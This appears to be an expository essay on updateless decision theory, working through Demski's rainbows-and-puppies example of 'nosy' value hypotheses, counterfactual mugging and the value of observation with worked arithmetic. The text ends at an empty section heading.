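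In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi rejects a caring measure that weights worlds by their mathematical simplicity. He argues that this measure appeals to people only because they have already seen how well simple laws work, so it is not a starting point. He puts about 0.1% of his own care on simplicity and spreads the rest over worlds that are dramatic, beautiful, just and so on.

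He nevertheless behaves more or less normally. Someone who finds himself in a world that looks governed by simple laws has little idea how to benefit a dramatic one, and Matolcsi estimates that only about 1% of his influence on what he values comes from his effects on dramatic worlds. He admits the numbers are more or less made up. The structure of the argument is still sound, because a world's weight, however large, is irrelevant to the choice if every available policy does equally well there.

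### Updating as a kind of indifference

An updateful agent also fits this description. Suppose an agent keeps its prior but ignores everything that happens in worlds where it does not make its present observation. After seeing tails in counterfactual mugging, it leaves out the heads world, so paying is worth −0.5 × 100 = −50 and refusing is worth 0. These are the updateful agent's values, −100 and 0, multiplied by the observation's prior weight of 0.5, so the two agents rank the options the same way as long as the policy doesn't affect that weight.

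On this account, the agent that refuses Omega and the agent that pays want different things, and neither has to be irrational. An agent can also fall between them, keeping a share k of its original concern for the heads world after seeing tails. It pays if 0.5 × k × 10,000 exceeds 50, that is, if k is above 0.01. If the prize were $101, k would have to be above 0.99. A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) similarly suggests that updating may be correct for people with indexical values, which are values that refer to oneself, such as a concern for one's own comfort.

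Indifference of this kind gives odd results when a policy affects whether the agent is there to observe anything. Suppose Omega lets an agent sleep for a century, by which time civilization has either flourished or collapsed. If civilization has flourished, Omega wakes the agent and hands it a button only if the agent would press it. If civilization has collapsed, Omega wakes the agent and hands it the button only if the agent would not press it. Pressing the button only gives the agent a mild shock. Each outcome has a weight of 0.5, and flourishing is worth 1,000, collapse 0 and the shock −1.

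An agent that cares about both worlds values pressing the button at 0.5 × 999 = 499.5 and not pressing at 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, so it does not press. If it counts only worlds in which it is awake, pressing is still worth 499.5, but not pressing is worth 0 because the flourishing world is no longer counted. It therefore presses the button and gives itself a shock, even though this cannot save civilization. An agent that updates in the usual way on being awake does the same.

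The indifferent agent also needs a utility for worlds that don't contain it. Choosing zero isn't neutral, because the zero point of a utility scale is normally arbitrary. If Omega woke the agent only when it predicted a press, moving the zero point could change the decision. Few people have preferences like this, so indifference works better as a translation of updating in simple cases than as a general account of what updating agents want.

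### Uncertainty about what is valuable

An agent may also be unsure what to count as good. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) handles this by treating what is valuable as a fact about the world. Each world assigns true or false to every proposition, including value hypotheses, which are candidate answers to what is valuable. A value hypothesis is therefore true in some worlds and false in others. The agent has a single utility function, which scores each world by the standard of the value hypothesis that is true there.

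Demski's example has two hypotheses, each with weight 0.5. In a rainbow world, filling the universe with rainbows scores 100 and filling it with puppies scores 0. In a puppy world, puppies score 90 and rainbows score 0. The agent can find out which world it is in before it acts.

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
| Always make puppies | 0.5 × 90 = 45 |
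| Make the good that is valuable in the actual world (the learning policy) | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95 |
| Make the other good | 0 |

The learning policy scores highest without any updating, because each world's score depends only on what the agent makes there. This would not hold if a hypothesis also assigned value to what happens in worlds where it is false.

Weight and utility remain interchangeable here. Weights of 10/19 on rainbows and 9/19 on puppies, with a score of 95 for the right good in either world, give the same four totals. The agent's choices therefore can't establish whether it thinks the hypotheses are equally likely and rainbows slightly more rewarding, or rainbows are slightly more likely and the rewards equal. In reply to a reader, Demski agrees that this treatment turns uncertainty about values into uncertainty about the correct prior, and adds that probabilities in UDT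 feel more like a "caring measure" anyway. He and his readers disagree about whether such a 50–50 weighting represents ignorance or what the agent wants.

### From policies back to weights

One can also start from a policy and ask which weights would make it best. Every policy has a score under each hypothesis. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy scores higher under at least one hypothesis and lower under none. The complete class theorem states that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes expected utility under some set of weights, provided that the agent can also use mixed policies, which pick among ordinary policies at random. Demski (2018) proves this in *Complete Class* for finitely many worlds and actions. His proof is about worlds, but it uses only each policy's list of scores, so it also works with hypotheses in place of worlds.

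With two hypotheses, A and B, each policy can be plotted as a point (x, y), where x is its score under A and y is its score under B. Demski's example has points at (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1). None of the three beats another on both scores, so (2, 2) seems to be Pareto-optimal, yet no choice of weights ranks it first. If A has weight a and B has weight 1 − a, the weighted score is 10 − 9a for (1, 10) and 1 + 9a for (10, 1). At least one of these is always 5.5 or more, while the weighted score for (2, 2) is always 2.

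Mixed policies remove the exception. A fair coin toss between the outer policies gives each hypothesis 5.5 on average, more than the 2 each gets at (2, 2). Biased coins give the other points on the line from (1, 10) to (10, 1), and (2, 2) lies well below that line.

The general proof uses the same picture. Mixing fills the space between points, so the attainable points form a solid shape without dents. Any point better than a Pareto-optimal point for one hypothesis and no worse for the other would lie above it, to its right, or both, and the shape contains no such point. A straight line can therefore be drawn through the Pareto-optimal point with the whole shape on one side and all the improvements on the other. The line's slope gives the weights. If A loses three units for every unit B gains along the line, B has three times A's weight. All points on the line then have the same weighted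 total, and no point in the shape has a higher one.

Some of the weights may be zero. A commenter, jessicata, pointed this out with a forecasting game like the one Bob plays against Alice. If Bob always states p = 0, no other policy does as well when the card is Low, so his policy is Pareto-optimal. But it maximizes expected utility only if High has zero weight. Demski, who had claimed that every weight would be positive, corrected the post.

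The picture also assumes that a mixed policy's score under a hypothesis is the average of the scores of the policies it mixes. This assumption is safe when nobody predicts the agent, but it can fail when a predictor responds to the agent's probabilities, as Theodora responds to Dorothea's. The argument is also a little awkward because it relies on coin tosses to justify probabilities. Demski sketches a way to avoid this by counting each sequence of tosses as part of a different world.

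The theorem doesn't single out any one set of weights. At the corner (10, 1), any weight on A of at least one half works. Along the line between the corners, only equal weights work, and they make all the points on the line equally good. An agent might choose the even split of 5.5 each because it seems fair. Equal weights would be consistent with this choice even though they didn't produce it. jessicata also made the criticism that the weights rationalize a policy and need not be how anyone arrived at it, and Demski largely agreed.

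cousin_it, who prefers to do without probabilities and give agents only a utility function over combined outcomes in all worlds, had found the same limit when merging two agents. Any Pareto-optimal merger of utility functions U and V acts as if it maximized aU + bV, and the theory is silent on a and b. If the points on the graph paper record how well policies suit two people, the weights become each person's influence on a joint decision, and Demski uses this version to argue for a form of utilitarianism. The geometry is the same whether the weights stand for likelihood, care or influence. An agent torn between two value hypotheses could set them by any of these standards, and *Geometric UDT* makes use of that latitude: the policy it selects by bargaining maximizes expected utility under some prior, though not under the agent's own.

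## Value hypotheses that care about every world alike

In the example of rainbows and puppies, under each hypothesis, what the agent makes matters only in the world where that hypothesis is true. But an agent that values rainbows could also want rainbows in the world where it would have valued puppies.

A nosy hypothesis (Demski's term is "nosy neighbor") is a value hypothesis that also assigns value to what happens in worlds where it is false. It is fully nosy if it counts all worlds equally. If both hypotheses in the example are fully nosy, UDT no longer recommends the learning policy. The agent instead makes rainbows in both worlds, even though it can easily find out which good is valuable.

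### Where the idea comes from

Demski raised the problem in 2018, in the comments on *Complete Class*, and traced it to a discussion with Alex Appel. He imagined a UDT agent that is unsure whether vegetarianism or "carnivorism" is right. The two views somehow make different predictions, so the agent can find out which world it is in. If neither view is nosy, vegetarianism covers only the meat eaten in the vegetarian world, and carnivorism only the meat eaten in the carnivore world. The agent can then satisfy both by eating meat only in the carnivore world. Under a nosy vegetarianism, meat eaten in the carnivore world also counts against the agent, so it can no longer satisfy both.

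cousin_it asked whether Demski had something like this in mind: a person thanks Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings, and concludes that eating them would have been wrong even if Zeus had revealed that they had none. To cousin_it this seemed irrational. Diffractor, another LessWrong user, confirmed that it was pretty much the idea and found it less irrational than cousin_it did.

cousin_it then described a reasonable attitude that sounds almost the same. A computer called HAL, which can malfunction, reports that cows have feelings. Someone who believes the report may conclude that eating cows would have been wrong even if HAL had malfunctioned and reported the opposite. This person needs no nosy values. There is a world where eating cows is acceptable and a world where it is not, and HAL's report is imperfect evidence about which one is actual. She condemns eating cows only where cows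 have feelings, whatever HAL says about them. The person who thanks Zeus condemns it even where they have none.

The subject came up again in Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), which argued that an updateless agent with a broad prior may never learn what it needs to know. cousin_it doubted this and offered a counterexample in which ordinary UDT seems to learn without trouble. One of two envelopes contains $100, and the other leads to a loss of $10,000. A long computation would show which is which. If a UDT agent has time for the computation, it runs it and opens the right envelope. If it doesn't, opening one at random has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10,000 = −$4,950, so it opens neither.

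Demski agreed that UDT learns in cases like this. He restated the problem with rainbows and puppies, first with hypotheses that count only their own worlds and then with nosy ones. cousin_it tried to translate the nosy version back into envelopes and got the contradictory claim that the left envelope contains the $100 even in the world where the right one does. cousin_it wondered whether valuing paperclips "even in the world where I value staples" made any more sense. Demski suggested saying instead that the actual agent values paperclips being made in a counterfactual world where its counterpart does not value them. This is at least consistent, because an agent can have a preference about a world in which it lacks that preference.

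*Geometric UDT* uses the same numbers and credits Diffractor with discovering and naming the phenomenon. In a comment on that essay, Demski says a hypothesis is nosy if it favors the same things for the agent whether or not it is the true account of the agent's values. He adds that there are other ways to be nosy, so this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

He also points out that a hypothesis can care about both worlds equally without caring about rainbows and puppies equally. The fully nosy rainbow hypothesis assigns the same value to rainbows in the rainbow world and in the puppy world, and no value to puppies anywhere.

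### How one world can contain facts about another

The definition seems to conflict with the agent's utility function. That function applies the puppy standard only to the puppy world, so it is hard to see how puppies in the rainbow world could add to a score.

Demski's answer depends on which propositions can be true in a world. Some are about whether there is a puppy at a particular place, and a simple puppy-loving utility function could count how many of these are true. (With infinitely many places, the count might be infinite, and the function would need repair.) Others are about what would have happened if things had been different. If the puppy world contains a fact about what the agent would have made in the rainbow world, that fact can count toward the puppy hypothesis's score too. The score still depends only on what is true in the puppy world, which includes this fact about the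 rainbow world.

In the notation of the updateless rule, U(puppy world, π) then depends on the action that π prescribes in the rainbow world.

None of this requires the rainbow world to exist, or even a definite fact about what would have happened there. A good stand-in for that fact is enough. Someone in the puppy world might think through or simulate in detail what would have happened in the rainbow world. The result of the simulation is an ordinary fact about the puppy world, and a utility function can refer to it. Demski calls such facts "windows to other worlds".

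A value hypothesis can care about what such simulations would produce even in a world where nobody runs them. If mathematical statements are true or false, some of them state what a given computation would produce, whether or not anyone carries it out. Demski's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule, so that the rule and the starting pattern determine everything that follows. A hypothesis that assigns value to puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life as a mathematical object, and not only in games that someone runs, is already nosy.

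Most concerns of this kind don't affect what the agent does. Demski pointed out in the 2024 exchange that an agent has no control over arbitrary computations, so puppies in them add the same amount to every policy's score. Problems arise with computations that model another world well. A good model of the rainbow world includes the agent and its choice there, so the model's output varies with the agent's policy, as Omega's prediction does in counterfactual mugging.

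Beliefs can produce the same effect without nosy values. Suppose that in the puppy world Omega simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies depending on what it sees. The puppy hypothesis still counts only the puppies in its own world, but their number depends on what the agent would make in the rainbow world. If Omega creates exactly as many puppies as the agent would make there, the scores are the same as under a fully nosy hypothesis. The lizards in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which reward agents in one world for their conduct in another, work in much the same way.

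The updateless rule treats the two cases the same because it uses only the numbers U(w, π). But if the dependence comes from Omega, someone could correct it by arguing that Omega probably doesn't exist, so its world deserves little weight. That argument is irrelevant if the agent simply values puppies in worlds that aren't its own.

Preferences that depend on unrealized possibilities also arise outside UDT. Someone who turns down a secure job for a risky one, and then becomes unemployed, may find unemployment worse because she could have had the secure job. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2017) extends Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to cover such preferences and shows that people who have them can still be maximizing desirability. In the job example, though, the missed alternative only changes how good or bad the actual outcome is. A fully nosy hypothesis goes further,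 because it counts goods in the other world exactly as it counts goods in its own.

### Rainbows and puppies with nosy hypotheses

Demski's two versions of the example use the same weights of 0.5 and the same payoffs of 100 for rainbows and 90 for puppies. They differ only in what each hypothesis counts. In the second version, both hypotheses are fully nosy, so a policy of always making rainbows scores 200 in the rainbow world, with 100 for the rainbows there and 100 for those in the puppy world.

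| Policy | Hypotheses count only their own worlds | Both hypotheses fully nosy |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0.5 × 90 = 45 | 0.5 × (90 + 90) = 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |
| Make puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world | 0 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 |
| Make rainbows in the rainbow world and puppies in the puppy world (the learning policy) | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95 |

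The learning policy is worth 95 in both versions, but the other three policies are worth more when the hypotheses are nosy. The value of making the wrong good in each world rises from 0 to 95, the same as learning, because both policies make each hypothesis's good in one world, and under nosy hypotheses that good counts equally in either world. The value of always making rainbows rises to 100, overtaking the learning policy.

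In the puppy world, making puppies adds 0.5 × 90 = 45 to the value of the agent's policy, because the puppy hypothesis counts them. Making rainbows there adds 0.5 × 100 = 50, because the rainbow hypothesis counts rainbows even when they are in the puppy world. Diffractor pointed out in 2018 that, in general, what happens in a world contributes to the prior expected utility through a mixture of all the utility functions, weighted by how much each cares about that world. Utility functions other than the builder's would therefore influence what the agent does in her world, which Diffractor considered a good reason not to build it.

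An updateful agent ignores the other world once it has seen its own. It follows the learning policy and gets an expected value of 95 under the prior, 5 less than the updateless agent.

The disagreement resembles the one over counterfactual mugging. By making rainbows in the puppy world, the updateless agent lowers that world's score by 90 and raises the rainbow world's score by 100. Demski acknowledged in 2024 that someone who sees nothing odd in nosy values might regard the problem as a set of counterfactual muggings and be content with UDT's recommendations. In counterfactual mugging, however, Omega gives the agent $10,000 in the heads world. Here, nobody predicts the agent, and nothing needs to be added to the rainbow world. Its score is higher only because the rainbow hypothesis also counts the rainbows made in the puppy world.

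Demski makes both hypotheses nosy, but with his payoffs, one nosy hypothesis can be enough to stop the agent from learning. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis is fully nosy and the puppy hypothesis counts only its own world. Always making rainbows is still worth 100 and learning is still worth 95, while making the wrong good in each world is worth 50 and always making puppies is worth 45, so the agent makes rainbows everywhere. If only the puppy hypothesis is nosy, learning is again worth 95, always making puppies is worth 90, always making rainbows is worth 50, and making the wrong good in each world is worth 45, so the agent learns.

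With these numbers, the outcome depends on the rainbow hypothesis, because rainbows score more than puppies for the same effort. No puppies are made, even when the puppy hypothesis values only what happens in its own world. Demski calls hypotheses like this "nice neighbors". A reader objected to the name, arguing that such neighbors don't care if everyone around them is being tortured.

### Partly nosy hypotheses

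Many nosy preferences are presumably weaker than this. A person might want good things to happen in worlds where her values are false, but care less about those than about good things in her own world. Demski works out only the two extremes, but the figures for the cases in between can be calculated from his payoffs with simple arithmetic.

Let k be the value that a hypothesis gives to its good in the other world, as a fraction of the value it gives to the same good in its own. With k = 0 the hypothesis isn't nosy, and with k = 1 it is fully nosy. If both hypotheses have the same k, the four policies are worth

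Always make rainbows: 50 + 50k
Always make puppies: 45 + 45k
Learning policy: 95
Make the wrong good in each world: 95k.

| k | Always rainbows | Always puppies | Learning policy | Wrong good in each world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 62.5 | 56.25 | 95 | 23.75 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 67.5 | 95 | 47.5 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 85.5 | 95 | 85.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 |

In the puppy world, making puppies contributes 0.5 × 90 and making rainbows contributes 0.5 × 100k, so the agent makes puppies there only if k is below 0.9. In the rainbow world, making rainbows contributes 50 and making puppies contributes 45k, so the agent makes rainbows for every k up to 1. Learning is best until k reaches 0.9, where it ties with always making rainbows. Above 0.9, the agent makes rainbows whatever it observes.

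A threshold of 0.9 makes learning look fairly safe, but it is that high only because the two goods are nearly equal in value and the two hypotheses are equally likely. More generally, let p be the prior weight of the rainbow hypothesis, r the value of rainbows by the rainbow standard, and s the value of puppies by the puppy standard. The learning policy is best when two conditions hold:

The agent makes puppies in the puppy world if (1 − p) · s > k · p · r, and it makes rainbows in the rainbow world if p · r > k · (1 − p) · s.

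Both conditions hold when k is less than the ratio of the smaller of p · r and (1 − p) · s to the larger. In Demski's example, this ratio is 45/50 = 0.9. If puppies were worth 20, it would be 10/50 = 0.2. If the rainbow hypothesis had a prior weight of 0.9 and the payoffs stayed at 100 and 90, it would be 9/90 = 0.1.

The last case shows that even a small amount of nosiness can let a strong prior determine what the agent makes. When k is 0, the agent makes the right good in each world however lopsided its prior is, as long as each hypothesis has some weight, because it can see which world it is in. When k is 0.2, an agent that starts 90% confident in rainbows makes rainbows even after seeing conclusive evidence for puppies.

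Learning is most robust under a prior that puts weight 9/19 on rainbows and 10/19 on puppies, which makes p · r and (1 − p) · s equal. With this prior, learning is best for every k below 1. When k is exactly 1, all four policies are worth about 94.7, so the agent is indifferent between them.

The fraction k can reflect how good the windows between worlds are, as well as preference. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis gives full value to rainbows in a simulation of the puppy world, but there is only a 30% chance that anyone in the rainbow world will run one. Rainbows made in the puppy world then add 0.3 × 100 = 30 to the rainbow world's expected score, as if k were 0.3. The agent still learns if the puppy hypothesis is at most fully nosy. If the rainbow hypothesis refers to mathematical facts instead, a low chance of simulation doesn't reduce k.

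Simulations could also raise k above 1. If people in each world run three accurate simulations of the other, and each hypothesis counts a simulated good as fully as a real one, k is 3. Learning is then worth 95, always making puppies 180, and always making rainbows 200. But making the wrong good in each world is worth 285, because in the world where a good is valuable, the agent doesn't make it but all three simulations do. This policy is best whenever k exceeds 100/90, or about 1.11. The agent still uses its observation, but only to choose the good that isn't valuable in its own world.

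### Whether care for other worlds reduces care for one's own

In the 2018 exchange, Demski thought the problem might be limited. He found it plausible that nosiness balances out as probability does, so that any weight a hypothesis gives to other worlds is taken from its own. In his later example, however, the fully nosy hypotheses keep their full weight on their own world and add equal weight on the other, which is why the rainbow world's score can reach 200.

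To test the suggestion, give each hypothesis one unit of care to divide between the two worlds. A hypothesis with nosiness k then gives its own world a share of 1/(1 + k) and the other world a share of k/(1 + k). Under full nosiness each share is one half, so rainbows are worth 50 in either world and puppies 45. The values of the four policies become

Always make rainbows: 0.5 × (50 + 50) = 50
Always make puppies: 0.5 × (45 + 45) = 45
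Learning policy: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 45 = 47.5
Make the wrong good in each world: 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 50 = 47.5

These are half the earlier figures, and the agent still makes rainbows everywhere. For partly nosy hypotheses, normalizing divides the value of every policy by 1 + k, so the ranking again stays the same. Always making rainbows is now worth 50 whatever k is, while the value of learning falls from 95 at k = 0 to 47.5 at k = 1. The two are equal when 95/(1 + k) = 50, which again gives k = 0.9. Nosiness now appears to make learning less valuable rather than rainbows more valuable, but the agent chooses the same policy.

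Normalizing does make a difference when some hypotheses are nosier than others. If the rainbow hypothesis is fully nosy and the puppy hypothesis counts only its own world, normalizing splits only the rainbow hypothesis's value between the worlds. Rainbows are then worth 50 in either world, and puppies are worth 90 in the puppy world. Learning is worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 90 = 70, and always making rainbows is worth only 50, so the agent learns. Without normalization, it made rainbows everywhere.

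The effect grows with the number of worlds. Suppose there are ten worlds with a weight of 0.1 each, and a different good is valued in each. Rainbows are worth 100 and the other nine goods 90. Only the rainbow hypothesis is nosy, and fully so. Without normalization, rainbows contribute 0.1 × 100 = 10 in every world, which beats the local good's 0.1 × 90 = 9 in the other nine, so the agent makes only rainbows. With normalization, the rainbow hypothesis gives each world a tenth of its care, so rainbows contribute 1 in each world and lose to the local good in those nine. But if all ten hypotheses are fully nosy and each spreads its care evenly, the other goods contribute only 0.9 each, and the agent again makes rainbows everywhere.

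Demski's suggestion therefore holds when a nosy hypothesis competes with restrained ones, but it doesn't help when all the hypotheses are equally nosy. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* contains a similar idea about the lizards. If utility is bounded and the lizards spread their rewards over many worlds, the reward for conduct in any one world is arguably smaller, which is as reassuring as a lower prior weight. But Demski also notes that the lizards could get around this by rewarding only agents that behave as required in every world, so that a single lapse forfeits the whole reward.

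A value hypothesis can be equally demanding. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis gives a score of 100 if the agent makes rainbows in both worlds and 0 otherwise, while the puppy hypothesis counts only its own world. No score exceeds 100, so the rainbow hypothesis has no more at stake than in the original example. The agent still makes rainbows in both worlds, because that is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. Learning and always making puppies are each worth 0.5 × 90 = 45, and making the wrong good in each world is worth 0.

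With ten worlds, meeting the demand would add 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the policy's value, but the agent would have to give up nine other goods that contribute 9 each, or 81 in total. The agent therefore makes the local good in those nine worlds. A hypothesis with a bounded score cannot add more to a policy's value than its prior weight multiplied by its highest score, however it weights the worlds.

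## First view: make whichever good is cheaper

cousin_it thinks that the agent that makes rainbows everywhere is right. In a comment on *Geometric UDT*, he takes Demski's assumptions at face value and draws the obvious conclusion from them. Neither of the fully nosy hypotheses cares which world turns out to be actual, so the agent has no reason to find out. It should make rainbows because they are cheaper.

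The natural objection is that an agent in the puppy world does learn something important, namely that it values puppies. Demski pressed this objection by distinguishing two meanings of a 50–50 weighting. If the weights describe a preference half for rainbows and half for puppies, he agrees that the agent should make only rainbows. If they are credences about values that the agent has but cannot yet state, he thinks it should serve whichever values it has.

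cousin_it asked whether a further assumption doesn't undo this distinction. The weights may be credences, but both hypotheses are also nosy and care about either world equally. Seen from the prior, each world is then just a place where the agent can make things, and both hypotheses have a stake in both places. An agent with mixed preferences would face exactly the same sum.

In an early draft that he posted with his reply, Demski calls the all-rainbow policy an avoidable catastrophe for people who turn out to love puppies. He then stops because he thinks he sees cousin_it's point, that the case for having the agent learn these people's values assumes the values are not nosy. His finished reply relies instead on what is better by the agent's true values, which is a different standard from prior expected utility.

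### Why one action is best in every world

cousin_it states his argument in a few sentences, but it holds for any number of worlds and goods. Let v_w(a) be the value that the hypothesis true in world w gives to the results of action a. Let m(x) be how much a hypothesis cares about what happens in world x, and let π(x) be the action that policy π prescribes for the agent's observation there. Suppose that all the hypotheses share the same m, that an action has the same results in every world, and that each hypothesis adds up value across worlds. The utility of a policy in world w is then

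U(w, π) = Σ_x m(x) · v_w(π(x)).

Putting this into the updateless rule and changing the order of the sums gives

V(π) = Σ_w P(w) · Σ_x m(x) · v_w(π(x)) = Σ_x m(x) · A(π(x)),

where A(a) = Σ_w P(w) · v_w(a).

A(a), the prior-weighted value of action a, does not depend on x, the world where the agent acts. If a* has the highest A, the agent cannot do better in any world than to take a*, so the policy of taking a* everywhere is best. If no other action ties with a*, any policy that takes another action in a world with positive m is strictly worse.

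A hypothesis is fully nosy when m(x) is 1 for every world. In Demski's example, A is 50 for rainbows and 45 for puppies, so rainbows in both worlds are worth 100. The proof also covers hypotheses that give some worlds more weight than others, as long as they all weight the worlds in the same proportions. Under these assumptions, the mixture of utility functions that Diffractor described is the same in every world.

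The sum splits up much as it did for the grower and her seedlings, so the agent can again choose its action for each observation separately. But the grower's sum for a frost forecast contained only the worlds with that forecast, while the sum for each observation here contains every hypothesis at its full prior weight.

### What an observation is worth

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never loses, in expectation, by making a free observation before it decides. The expected gain is positive if the observation has any chance of changing the decision, and zero if the same act is best whatever the agent sees. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a version of the theorem in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

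The proof compares an agent that decides now with one that looks first. The first picks the one act with the highest total over all possible observations. The second picks the best act for each observation, and the sum of the results is at least as high as the first agent's total. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to a government that wants to raise total income and must choose a tax regime. Giving each State the regime that suits it best yields at least as much income as imposing one regime on the whole country. The totals are equal if a single regime is best for every State.

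When the hypotheses count only their own worlds, making the best single good is worth 50 and making the best good in each world is worth 50 + 45 = 95, so looking first adds 45. When they are fully nosy, rainbows are the best good in each world and contribute 50 in both. Deciding now and looking first are then both worth 100, so the agent should not give up any value to make the observation.

Unlike an updateless agent, an updateful agent with the same hypotheses does worse, by its own prior, if it looks before choosing. Good's proof, as Ahmed and Salow set it out, requires that the act and the world together determine the prize. Nosy values violate this requirement, because the prize for making rainbows in the rainbow world is 200 or 100 depending on what the agent would make in the puppy world. An updateful agent that chooses without looking makes rainbows in both worlds and expects 100.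 If it looks, it will make puppies in the puppy world, which lowers its expectation to 95. With a prior weight of 0.9 on rainbows, it expects 180 without looking and 99 if it looks.

Skyrms describes a similar reluctance in a variant of Newcomb's problem where the experimenter offers a peek under the opaque box. An evidential decision theorist refuses because he knows he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and his taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. An updateless agent has no reason to avoid either observation, because seeing something doesn't change how it ranks policies. After looking, it can still make rainbows or take one box.

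Ahmed and Salow conclude from other counterexamples to Good's theorem that looking is rational only as a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. This fits the present case, where an agent whose hypotheses are all fully nosy can make its act depend on which hypothesis is true but would gain nothing by doing so.

### Hypotheses that care about different worlds

The proof's strongest assumption is that all the hypotheses share the same measure of how much each world matters. If each hypothesis i, with prior weight p_i, has its own measure m_i, its influence over the action in world x is p_i · m_i(x). This influence can vary between worlds, so different actions can be best in different worlds.

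*Complete Class* describes two structurally similar theorems about group decisions. In the first, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, the members agree about the facts but want different things. Any Pareto-optimal decision maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. In the second, by Andrew Critch, the members also disagree about what they will observe, and the weights shift towards those whose predictions come true. Fully nosy hypotheses are like the members of Harsanyi's group. A hypothesis that counts only its own world is like a member of Critch's group who is certain that world is actual and loses all influence once the group observes a different one.

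A hypothesis that counts only its own world can therefore give the agent a reason to look, as the restrained rainbow hypothesis did earlier. A restrained puppy hypothesis does so only if its prior weight q is above 10/19, or about 0.53, since only then is 90q greater than 100(1 − q).

With more hypotheses, an observation can provide some information that is useful and some that is not. Suppose the rainbow and puppy hypotheses have weights of 0.3 each and are fully nosy, while a third hypothesis, with weight 0.4, values music at 100 but only in its own world. Rainbows contribute 30 in any of the three worlds and puppies contribute 27. Music contributes 40 in the music world and nothing elsewhere. The best policy is to make music in the music world and rainbows in the other two, for a total of 100, compared with 90 for rainbows everywhere. Finding out whether the music hypothesis is true is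 therefore worth 10 to the agent, but distinguishing the rainbow world from the puppy world is still worth nothing. If music had a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each, music would contribute 20 in its own world, compared with 40 for rainbows, and observation would again be worth nothing to the agent.

A 2018 result also depends on hypotheses that care about different things. When Demski raised the problem of nosy values that year, cousin_it replied that his recent result on value learning in UDT worked very nicely and avoided it. He very probably meant *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018), which a comment in the same thread links to.

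The essay considers two rules for assigning probabilities when an agent may be copied. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives a world no extra weight for containing more copies of the agent. The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies a world's weight by the number of copies. In each round of a game, the odds are 1 to N that the agent will become N² copies. The agent chooses either a dollar for each copy if this happens or a dollar if it doesn't. With N = 10, SIA gives odds of 10 to 1 in favor of being in the world with many copies, and SSA gives odds of 10 to 1 against. Everyone who exists at the end of a round remembers the earlier rounds and plays the next.

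A UDT agent values each final copy's winnings by the average of the weights that SSA and SIA give to that copy. Although it never changes this formula, its copies bet as if each had updated on its own history. Those that remember more rounds with copying than without bet on more copying, and the rest bet against it. With N = 10, a copy that remembers five rounds with copying and three without has 100 times as much weight under SIA as under SSA. Its next bet mostly affects descendants that also have far more weight under SIA, so it makes the bet that is best under SIA.

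SSA and SIA therefore act like value hypotheses that are hardly nosy, because each gives most weight to the copies whose memories support it. This shows that an agent can learn without updating, but it does not help with Demski's example, where each hypothesis gives full weight to the world whose evidence contradicts it. The agent's apparent learning comes entirely from how its values weight the copies, and a commenter on the essay observed that these weights could be chosen to imitate any rule of updating, even one that no Bayesian would accept.

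### How far the choice reduces to cost

cousin_it's word "cheaper" fits Demski's numbers because rainbows and puppies differ in nothing but cost. Demski gives puppies the lower score because they are harder to produce. Neither of them works out what happens when the goods differ in other ways, but the answer follows from the formula for A with a little arithmetic.

Suppose that each world has 100 units of resources and that a rainbow costs one unit. A puppy then costs 100/90, or about 1.11, and each item is worth 1 by the standard of the hypothesis that values it. Spending a unit on a good adds

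p · v / c

to the value of the policy, where p is the prior weight of the hypothesis that values the good, v is the value of one item and c is its cost. The agent makes the good with the highest figure. Cost alone settles the matter only if p · v is the same for every good, as it is when the odds and the value per item are both equal.

| Case | Rainbows, per unit | Puppies, per unit | Agent makes |
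|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's example | 0.5 | 0.45 | Rainbows |
| Puppy hypothesis has weight 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.54 | Puppies |
| A puppy is worth 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.675 | Puppies |
| A puppy costs 10 and its hypothesis has weight 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.095 | Puppies |

In the last case the agent makes puppies although they cost ten times as much as rainbows. So an agent using UDT with nosy hypotheses considers price, but also how likely each hypothesis is and how much is at stake under it. Comparing the stakes requires a common scale for the two hypotheses' values. The agent does ignore any later evidence about which hypothesis is true.

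With Demski's payoffs, the agent switches from rainbows to puppies once the puppy hypothesis has a prior weight above 10/19. Raising that weight from 0.52 to 0.53 takes the agent from making no puppies in either world to making only puppies in both, while conclusive evidence has no effect. Anyone who accepts cousin_it's argument therefore needs to be fairly sure that the prior is right.

Observation becomes useful again if the goods are easier to make in some worlds than in others. Suppose the agent can make 120 puppies in the puppy world instead of 90. Puppies there contribute 0.5 × 120 = 60, more than the 50 from rainbows, so the agent makes puppies in the puppy world and rainbows in the rainbow world. It is responding only to how many puppies it can make, although it looks like it is learning what is valuable. If puppies are instead easier to make in the rainbow world, the agent makes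 puppies there and rainbows in the puppy world. That policy is worth 60 + 50 = 110, compared with 100 for rainbows everywhere and 95 for the learning policy.

Someone who saw only the first of these agents could easily mistake it for one that learns values. To tell the difference, they would have to know what the agent would do if the prices were reversed.

### Diminishing returns

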